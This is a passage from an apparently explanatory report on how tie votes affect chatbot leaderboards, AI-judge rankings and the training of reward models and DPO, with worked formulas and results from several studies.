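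They used three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 of 17 models that interpret images. Ties made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set. These figures probably include votes that both responses were bad, because plain ties made up a smaller share of the Search Arena sample described earlier.

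The study tested four online rating systems, which adjust two models' ratings after every vote. In Elo, the adjustment is

$$\text{new rating} = \text{old rating} + K(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

where a tie counts as a result of 0.5 and *K* sets the size of the step. A model that leads its opponent by 120 points has an expected result of 0.67. If they tie and *K* is 10, the leader loses 1.7 points and the other model gains as many. Every tie therefore narrows the gap.

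Tang and colleagues went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a tie whenever the two models' chances of winning were within a set margin of each other. They did this once with all updates and once without updating on ties, but still predicted the ties both times. As a control, they also skipped the same number of updates at random.

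| Rating system | Average change in accuracy without tie updates | With the same number of random updates left out |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated online | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, so the absolute gains are small. For the online Bradley–Terry system on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. But 18 of the 23 improvements tested were statistically significant, and the control rules out fewer updates alone as the explanation. Skipping the tie updates also gave a better trade-off between predicting ties and predicting winners at every margin the researchers used for predicting a tie, so the gain didn't come at the expense of predicting ties.

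In the experiment, a tie usually carried less information than a decided vote about which model would win next. This doesn't show that a leaderboard should discard ties, partly because all four systems work online, updating ratings as votes arrive. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that online scores don't converge to the true value even if one exists, while scores fitted to all the data at once do. Uninformative votes therefore keep disturbing an online rating, but much of that disturbance would average out in a single fit to the whole dataset. The gain from discarding ties was largest for Elo, which, unlike Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, doesn't track how uncertain each rating is.

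To find out which questions produce ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37) and on questions rated 0 for subjectivity (risk ratio 1.35). If the usual tie rate were 35%, a risk ratio of 1.37 would raise it to about 48%. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective questions produced fewer ties.

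This fits the capital-of-France explanation, but the effect occurs only at the extremes of the scale. Most questions with a difficulty above 0 produce ties at the ordinary rate, and the study doesn't explain those ties. The ratings come from an AI model, and the comparison shows only a correlation. The study also doesn't separate ties between two good responses from ties between two bad ones, though ties between bad responses are presumably more common on hard questions.

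A tie on an easy question can be the right verdict on the two responses without being evidence of how the models compare on harder questions. Suppose A beats B on 75% of hard questions, with no ties, and the evaluator adds an equal number of easy questions on which they always tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each model cuts A's lead from 191 points to 89, while dropping ties leaves it at 191. Dropping ties gives the better estimate for hard questions, but counting them better reflects how often a user who asks both kinds would benefit from choosing A.

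Tang and colleagues also checked whether closely rated models tie more often. They sorted all 106,000 text comparisons into ten groups by the difference between the two models' ratings. The risk ratio for a tie stayed close to 1 in every group except the one with the largest differences, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. They conclude that closeness in rating has no substantial connection with ties.

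That result counts less against the tie models than it seems to, because they also predict only a weak connection between ties and the rating gap when the gap is of ordinary size. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts 34% for models 100 points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. Rao–Kupper predicts 33% and 26%. A tie rate about a tenth lower for the most unequal models is close to what Davidson's formula predicts at 200 points. The result shows that you can infer little about the gap from a single tie, which would be true under either model.

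Human data in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggest a stronger connection between how closely chatbots are matched and how often they tie. Closely matched chatbots tied nearly twice as often as chatbots overall. The tie rates are much lower than the 30% to 40% in the other study, so the two studies probably count different votes as ties, and votes that both responses are bad may depend less on how closely the models are matched.

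### Noise and steady preferences

Whatever rule the leaderboard uses for ties, some verdicts on near-equal pairs will be arbitrary. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but bias doesn't.

The next table shows the difference on the Elo scale for two equally good models and a judge that must always choose. The judge either picks at random or slightly prefers one model's style and picks it 55% of the time:

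| Comparisons | Range of 95% of gaps from random verdicts | Expected gap from a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −68 to +68 | 35 |
| 1,000 | −22 to +22 | 35 |
| 10,000 | −7 to +7 | 35 |

Chance can easily hide the preference or produce a larger gap by itself when there are only 100 comparisons. Its effect is negligible at 10,000, so the leaderboard shows a false lead with high statistical confidence.

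Random verdicts don't change the order of unequal models in the long run either. If A would win 70% of comparisons on merit but half of the verdicts are random, it will win 60%. A stays ahead, but the gap is smaller, so the evaluator needs more comparisons to detect it.

Arena's leaderboard gives each model a unique rank and a rank spread, which shows the uncertainty from limited votes. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow. Two models with overlapping spreads are statistically tied, even if no voter called their responses a tie. The intervals don't account for biases that voters share. If such a bias shifts a model's rank, more votes would narrow the spread around the wrong rank.

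### Two equivalent workflows

In the study behind TraceJudgeBench, Zhao and colleagues tested how a steady preference affects a ranking. They had AI judges compare four versions of a question-answering system on 200 HotpotQA questions. One version gave only the answer, one a full explanation, one the same full explanation with citations, and one a partial explanation with citations. The judges compared all six pairs in both orders, which made 2,400 verdicts per judge and method. A version got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its score is the percentage of possible points it earned.

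The two full versions should get the same score. If each always beat the two weaker versions and always tied with the other, both would score 83.3%.

| Judge and method | Answer only | Full | Full with citations | Partial with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 19.4 | 66.6 | 98.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5, TRACE | 2.6 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain prompt | 2.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 31.3 |
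| Claude Sonnet 4.6, TRACE | 2.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, plain prompt | 1.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, TRACE | 2.0 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 34.9 |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 placed the version with citations 32 points ahead of the equivalent version without them. TRACE, a two-call method that removes citations before the comparison, cut the gap to 0.2 points. Nearly all of the original gap came from direct comparisons between the two full versions, in which GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 371 times out of 400 and called a tie in the other 29.

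GPT-5.5 also ranked the bottom two versions differently under the two methods. With the plain prompt, the answer-only version came third, just ahead of the partial explanation with citations, but with TRACE the answer-only version came last by a wide margin. A preference for citations can't explain the plain-prompt ranking, because the version ranked last there had citations.

The direct comparisons also show how the tie rule interacts with a steady preference. The next table converts them into gaps on the Elo scale, considering only these two versions:

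| Judge and method | Wins with citations | Wins without | Ties | Gap with half wins | Gap with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 371 | 0 | 29 | 570 | Infinite |
| Claude, plain prompt | 147 | 0 | 253 | 134 | Infinite |
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 4 | 1 | 395 | 3 | 241 |
| GPT-5.5, TRACE | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | None |
| Claude, TRACE | 1 | 0 | 399 | 1 | Infinite |
| DeepSeek, TRACE | 23 | 5 | 372 | 16 | 265 |

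When one side wins every decided comparison, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap always fits the data better. Comparisons with other models or a statistical correction would keep the rating finite, but the gap can still depend heavily on how ties are counted. DeepSeek called a tie in nearly 99% of its plain verdicts. Counting those ties as half wins gives a gap of 3 points, while dropping them gives a gap of 241 points based on only five verdicts.

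Counting a tie as half a win for each side limits the ranking error when a judge calls most equal pairs ties and errs in one direction on the rest. When ties hide real differences, as in the judges' stricter verdicts on TraceJudgeBench's moderate pairs, the same method understates the gap. An operator who drops ties should at least publish how many decided comparisons remain for each pair.

The test was designed to expose a preference for citations, so it shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure its usual size. On a real leaderboard, models differ in many ways, and a better model may also cite more.

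### Rankings that agree with accuracy

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports a much larger test, which gives more reason for confidence. The test used five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K (school maths problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For each benchmark, 10 to 27 models answered in free form, and an AI judge compared their answers in pairs without seeing the correct answer. Remeli and Hardt converted the judge's choices into a Bradley–Terry ranking and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

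The judge had to choose the answer it was more confident was correct, with no option to call a tie. Yet in about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. Remeli and Hardt kept the forced choices on these pairs in the data instead of removing them or counting them as ties.

The rankings still agreed closely. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, recovering the accuracy ranking would have required swapping only 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the five benchmarks, and 20% on SimpleQA.

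The judge tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer even when both answers were right or both were wrong. When Remeli and Hardt built a ranking only from these pairs, it still agreed with accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. If the judge had chosen at random in these pairs, its choices would have averaged out and the other pairs would have determined the ranking.

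Part of the explanation is what the paper calls echo, when a model continues past its final answer by repeating it or starting to answer new questions. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the share of echoing answers ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Less accurate models echoed more, and the judge penalized echoing.

To test whether echo caused the preference, Remeli and Hardt took 500 BBH pairs in which neither answer echoed and both were right or both wrong. The judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A lowered that rate to 29%, and adding it to B raised the rate to 81%. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the repetition made no significant difference.

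The judge had a steady preference between equally correct answers, which helped the ranking because it favoured the more accurate models. In the citation test, the judge's preference favoured one of two equivalent systems and distorted the ranking. More comparisons would strengthen both effects. The evaluator needs to know whether the feature the judge prefers correlates with quality among the models on the leaderboard.

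Echo is unlikely to help much with strong models. If two leading systems both stop where they should, the judge has to rely on something else, such as length or formatting, which may not favour the more accurate one. As models improve, both answers are right in more pairs, so preferences for length or formatting decide more of the verdicts.

Remeli and Hardt also excluded closely matched models, keeping only models that differed from one another by at least one percentage point in accuracy. This removed about 22% of the models on average. When they put the closely matched models back for GSM8K, raising the number from 27 to 41, Kendall's tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. This small drop is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but Kendall's tau averages over all pairs of models, so it can stay high even if the order of the top few is close to random.

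On some benchmarks, rankings were more accurate when they used only the response pairs with a clear winner. When Remeli and Hardt kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. Dropping ties would have produced the same improvement if the judge had called ties on all the other response pairs and only on those. Without an answer key, though, the evaluator depends on the judge to recognise those pairs, and judges often call ties on the wrong ones.

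A weak judge's preferences can still contain useful information, though not always much. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly. When it marked single answers as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking had 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order, almost twice as many as the ranking from its forced choices. But with Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B as judges on the same benchmark, forced choices gave a Kendall's tau of only 0.16 and 0.24, which means that about 40% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

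### Correcting for a known preference

If the evaluator knows what the judge prefers, the Bradley–Terry model can include it. Remeli and Hardt estimated the effects of length, headers, bold text and lists along with the models' strengths. They write the strength of model *i* as *θ*ᵢ, the logarithm of *π*ᵢ, and the probability becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + w \cdot x)}}$$

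where *x* records the differences in style between the two answers and *w* measures how much the judge cares about each. In a separate correction, they also estimated how much the judge favoured models from its own developer. Both corrections changed the rankings only slightly, which suggests that these preferences weren't distorting the order much on these benchmarks.

The correction works only if the feature varies within a model's responses. If one system always cites sources and another never does, the formula can't separate the value of citations from the strength of the systems from their comparisons alone. It also adjusts only for features that someone thought to include. Remeli and Hardt's list of style features didn't include echo, which they found had a strong effect.

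### The tie rule on the main public arena

Arena uses a similar correction for its style-controlled rankings of human votes. In its announcement of the Arena-Rank code, LMArena lists the Bradley–Terry model and an extension for features such as style. It doesn't mention Rao–Kupper, Davidson or any other model that includes ties as an outcome. The code must therefore convert ties into a form that Bradley–Terry can use, or leave them out.

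The announcement doesn't specify how ties are counted. In its example, a user loads a public set of votes and passes the column of winners to the ranking code without first removing the ties. Ties are most likely counted as half wins, given the method in the 2024 paper and the older code that counted "both are bad" the same way.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged version of one of Arena's public datasets, codes a tie as 0.5 and a vote that both responses are bad as 0, the same as a loss. This records that voters rejected both models, which counting the vote as half a win for each would not. But it doesn't fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which one side's loss has to be the other's win.

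According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models automatically since July 30, 2026, through AutoEvals, which uses reward models based on millions of user preferences. If the training data leave out tie votes or turn them into arbitrary wins, the reward models may learn differences that the voters didn't see.

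## Training preference models on ties

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses with a recorded winner. When human or AI judges call a tie, the developer can discard the pair, pick a winner arbitrarily, or use a training method that accepts ties. Two studies from 2024 suggest that a method designed for ties can use them without making the trained model worse. However, neither study used ties labelled by people, and a tie label can do harm when one response was better.

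### How a model learns from a pair

As on leaderboards, the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap *d* between the winner's score and the loser's into a probability that the winner would win. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model's predicted probability that the preferred response wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by ln 4, or about 1.39, the probability is 80% and the loss is 0.22. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The developer then trains a chatbot to write responses that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

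Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It uses the same loss but calculates the gap from the chatbot's own probabilities:

$$d = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

*π*(*y*) is the probability that the chatbot writes response *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) is the same probability for a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the chatbot from before training. The winner is *w* and the loser is *l*. *β* sets how strongly training holds the chatbot near the reference. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the gap is ln 4.

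A wider gap always lowers this loss, which is useful when the winner is actually better. But when two responses are equally good and the winner is arbitrary, training still makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

Many developers avoid this by leaving out close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Llama 3's developers kept pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the two that their reward model scored highest and lowest. Many datasets have no ties to discard, because the instructions to annotators usually rule them out.

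### Three ways to keep a tie

The simplest way to keep a tie in the training data is to count it as half a win for each response, as many leaderboards do. The loss for a tie is then the average of the loss if the first response had won and the loss if the second had won.

The developer can instead replace the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, which both give ties their own probability. The loss for a tied pair is then the negative logarithm of the tie probability. The next table compares the three losses for a tied pair, with both tie models set so that equal responses tie half the time. In the Rao–Kupper model, this requires a threshold *ν* of 3.

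| Gap between the two scores | Half label | Rao–Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ln 4 (1.39) | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| ln 16 (2.77) | 1.45 | 1.98 | 1.14 |

All three losses are lowest when the scores are equal, so they pull the scores of tied responses together. Rao–Kupper pulls harder than the half label, and Davidson pulls more gently.

A tie model's main advantage is that it can distinguish ties from divided opinion. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses. The half-label method gives the same total loss whether all of them call a tie or 50 prefer each response, whatever the gap between the two rewards. A reward model trained this way therefore can't predict whether the next person will call a tie or have a strong preference, but a tie model can if the developer fits the tie threshold to the data.

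A win also counts as stronger evidence in a tie model than in an ordinary model, because the judge could have called a tie and didn't. At equal scores, Rao–Kupper gives each response a 25% chance of winning, so a recorded win has a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.69 in ordinary training. When the winner already leads by ln 4, training with Rao–Kupper pushes the scores apart about twice as strongly as ordinary training does.

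The third way is to collect ordered labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and train on the degree of preference. A developer could count "slightly better" as 0.7 of a win. The loss would then be lowest when the gap between the two responses' scores is 0.85, where the predicted chance of winning is 70%, and a wider gap would increase the loss.

Another option is to subtract a margin from the gap before calculating the loss. The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so clear wins need a larger lead. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier version of DPO with a fixed margin has the same loss for wins as the Rao–Kupper version but cannot use ties. Ordered labels depend on annotators sharing a standard, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's tie.

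### What tied pairs did to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested DPO with and without ties on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. For each sentence, they used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties.

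In the summarisation data, humans had picked a winner for every pair. To find ties, the researchers first trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO. For each prompt, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest gap as a tie. This changed about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three tasks. The winner in each tied pair was the slightly higher-scoring translation or the human choice. The best systems were all trained on clear pairs alone, which supports the usual practice of discarding close pairs.

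The researchers then trained on the same mixture with Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO. The resulting models produced translations and summaries about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but drifted less from the reference model.

The formula for DPO's ideal result explains why ties reduce drift. If people prefer the first response with probability *p*, ideal training changes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to

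$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When *β* is 0.5, a *p* of 80% multiplies the original ratio by 16. A *p* of 50% leaves it unchanged, so each tied pair trains the chatbot to keep the ratio it started with.

Tie labels have no effect at the start of DPO. The chatbot and the reference model are identical at that point, so the difference in implicit reward between any two responses is zero, which is already the ideal value for a tie. Tie labels take effect only after training on pairs with a preferred response has changed the chatbot, and they then limit how far apart the implicit rewards of tied responses move. Ties may be more useful for training a separate reward model, because it can start with very different scores for two equally good responses.

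Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties, using 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs. They turned each model's gap into a verdict with the Rao–Kupper formula, which predicts a tie whenever the gap is below about 0.85. These are the results for the translation models with the weakest pull towards the reference:

| Training | Accuracy on all pairs | On clear pairs | On tied pairs |
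|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties included | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, ties included | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Any ranking by three-way accuracy depends on how common ties are, and half of these pairs were ties. If ties made up less than about a quarter of the pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs would have the highest accuracy.

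The model trained without ties gave tied pairs score gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of that size means odds of over 500,000 to one that one response is better. With Rao–Kupper training, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. Discarding ties can therefore produce a model that is almost certain one response is better when the two are about equally good.

Chen and colleagues left out an important comparison with half labels, a simpler method that also stops training from separating tied responses. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO clearly handled ties better than ordinary DPO with a near-arbitrary winner, but half labels might have done as well. The experiments also used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between runs.

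The pairs labelled as ties may not be equal in quality. The researchers used BLEURT to select the tied translations for both training and the recognition test, and it may have missed differences that a translator would notice. In the summarisation data, people had preferred one summary in every pair that they relabelled as a tie.

### The bias from ignoring ties

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of a pair that people may have chosen between arbitrarily, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records the first as the winner, but ten reward models gave the two responses almost the same score on average.

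Liu and colleagues calculated what happens if people's real preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model, but they have to choose a winner every time and break ties at random. A reward model trained on their choices will underestimate the true gap *d* and learn this one instead:

$$\hat{d} = d + \ln\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

Suppose the true gap is ln 4 and the threshold *ν* is 3. People would prefer the better response 57% of the time, prefer the worse one 8% of the time, and otherwise see no difference. If they split the ties evenly, the better response gets 75% of the choices. The reward model learns a gap of 1.08 instead of 1.39, or odds of about three to one instead of four to one.

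Labeling each tie as 0.5 produces the same bias, because it also gives each response half of the ties. Only a model that includes a probability of ties would recover the full gap, provided the Rao–Kupper assumptions hold.

The bias shrinks the gaps between responses but never reverses them, so a developer who wants only the best of several responses would choose the same one. The bias matters more in training, where a smaller gap gives the preference less weight against the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

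The calculation also depends on people breaking ties at random. If they chose the better response in 65% of the pairs they would have called ties, the better response in the example would get 80% of all choices and the bias would disappear. Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence answers were right about 65% of the time, so the bias in real data may be much smaller than the calculated bias.

Liu and colleagues wanted to test training with ties but had no human tie labels, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553.

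They then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with ordinary DPO and a Rao–Kupper version, on mixtures with different shares of ties. The language model that hadn't labelled the ties judged the results. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won well over half of the decided comparisons when all the training pairs were ties.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chatbot starts as a copy of the reference model, as is usual in DPO, training it only on ties with the Rao–Kupper version leaves it unchanged. That version may have done better only because ordinary DPO made the chatbot worse by training on near-arbitrary winners. The experiment doesn't compare keeping ties with discarding them, which is the choice most developers face.

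### Learning a range of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) handles close responses with a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

Suppose response A has a 60% chance of being rated 8 and a 40% chance of being rated 7, while response B has a 50% chance of each. A gets the higher rating 30% of the time, B gets it 20% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. The model therefore produces a tie probability without an extra threshold.

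Training doesn't make use of the model's predicted probability of equal ratings. Every pair in the data has a winner, and the loss counts equal ratings as a failure to prefer the winner. For example, if the model gives A a 30% chance of the higher rating, B a 20% chance, and equal ratings a 50% chance, the loss when A wins is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, even though the model favors B only 20% of the time. A developer with tie labels could train on the probability of equal ratings for tied pairs, but the paper doesn't try this.

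Its second method adds information about the quality of each response, which a tie label lacks. Annotators mark each response as good, normal or bad, and training moves the ratings of good responses towards 7 to 9 and those of bad ones towards 1 to 3. Two good responses then get high ratings and two bad ones get low ratings, whereas an ordinary pairwise loss affects only the gap between the two ratings. Each pair must still have a winner, even when both responses have the same label.

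The quality labels helped most when people supplied them carefully. On role-play conversations with detailed human labels, they raised the overall score from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training data also included general conversations without quality labels. On general data, labelled mostly by an AI model, they improved results on a benchmark of verifiable answers by 1.1 to 2.1 points but had mixed effects elsewhere. The researchers suspect that errors in the AI labels caused the mixed results.

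In the same study, using a reward model's most likely rating instead of its average rating lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced too many ties. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges that score responses separately.

### A test with many right answers

A reward model should recognise when several answers are equally good, however its developer trained it. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests this with 102 prompts that have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its two-part score, described above, measures whether every right answer beats every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

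Suppose two reward models score four answers to the rainbow question, and a chatbot that gives each answer equally often then trains on those scores. In theory, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to *e* to the power of its score divided by *β*. The table uses a *β* of 1:

| Answer | Score from model P | Chatbot's answers after training | Score from model Q | Chatbot's answers after training |
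|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8.2 | 38% | 9.0 | 79% |
| Green | 8.0 | 31% | 7.5 | 18% |
| Violet | 7.9 | 28% | 5.5 | 2% |
| Brown | 5.0 | 2% | 5.0 | 1% |

Both reward models score every right answer above brown, so both pass the first part. Model P also passes the second, because its lowest right answer scores 2.9 points above brown while its right answers differ by only 0.3. Model Q fails the second, because its lowest right answer scores 0.5 points above brown while its right answers differ by 3.5. A chatbot trained on Q's scores would say "red" most of the time and "violet" hardly more often than "brown". A chatbot's answers stay both correct and varied when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers.

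In the results published with the benchmark in 2025, two AI judges from Contextual AI had the highest Ties scores, at 90.6 and 90.1. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. The reward model with the best overall result, from Skywork, scored 81.2. With only 102 prompts, a difference of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

A model doesn't need tie labels to do well on this test. The benchmark's developers trained reward models on ordinary pairs with a winner, using the Bradley–Terry model, and one based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3. The choice of data mattered a lot. A smaller model based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 when trained on one set of preferences, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both together. If the training pairs vary enough, they can teach the model what makes an answer right without anyone labeling "red" and "green" as equal.

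Coarse scores make it hard to pick the single best response, but they can be an advantage here. An AI judge that gives every right answer a 10 and every wrong answer a 1 would get full marks. That is fair on these prompts because the right answers are interchangeable, but it wouldn't show whether the judge can detect a small difference between two strong essays or proofs.

It is also unclear how well the Ties score predicts a reward model's usefulness. Across 113 reward models, it correlated less than most other subset scores with success at choosing the best of 16 responses. The developers point out that the tasks in this comparison don't test the same skill as Ties. A fairer check would be to train chatbots with different reward models and measure how varied their correct answers are.

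The subset also doesn't suit judges that pick the single best response from a group, because a prompt with several equally right answers has no single best response. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu et al., 2026) uses judges of this kind and reports results only for the benchmark's other five subsets.

### When mistaken ties become training labels

All of these training methods assume that most tie labels are correct. When a judge is too weak to compare the responses and mistakenly labels them as ties, a model trained on those labels learns to ignore the flaws the judge missed.

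The earlier example of two judges comparing proofs shows how much this could matter. On the 50 pairs with an error in one proof, the capable judge called 5 ties and the outmatched judge 40. Suppose that both judges were right about the rest, and that a reward model learns one gap for this kind of error. The table gives the odds that it would learn in favour of the sound proof:

| Judge | Half label | Rao–Kupper, *ν* = 3 | Ties discarded |
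|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, 5 ties and 45 wins | 19 to 1 | 27 to 1 | No limit |
| Outmatched, 40 ties and 10 wins | 1.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | No limit |

When the training data includes ties from a judge too weak to compare the responses reliably, the reward model barely penalizes the error. Modeling ties explicitly works no better than counting each tie as half a win for each response. Training a chatbot on these scores would do little to discourage the error.

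Discarding the ties removes this false lesson. The sound proof wins every remaining pair, so the learned gap keeps growing as training continues. But only ten pairs are left, and these probably contain the errors that were easiest to spot, so the reward model may learn nothing about the harder ones.

Forcing the outmatched judge to choose would help only if its guesses were better than chance. If it guessed at random on the 40 pairs, the reward model would learn roughly the same odds as with half labels, but with more noise.

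Neither of the two studies of DPO with ties tested this directly, but both provide indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues got slightly worse results with Qwen's tie labels than with Llama's, and suggest that Qwen called ties too readily. This comparison is weak evidence because the two experiments also used different judges to evaluate the trained models.

The summarisation test by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging. People had preferred one summary in each of the relabelled pairs, yet treating those pairs as ties did not visibly worsen the results. Many of those preferences may have been close to arbitrary. But another reward model judged the final summaries, and it could have missed the same differences as the model that picked the ties.

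A developer can reduce the risk of training on mistaken ties by having experts or a stronger judge check a sample first. If most are correct, training on the ties can keep the model from learning false differences. If many are mistaken, leaving the ties out is safer.

More specific verdicts would make this easier, because the developer could leave out every pair that the judge marked "cannot tell".
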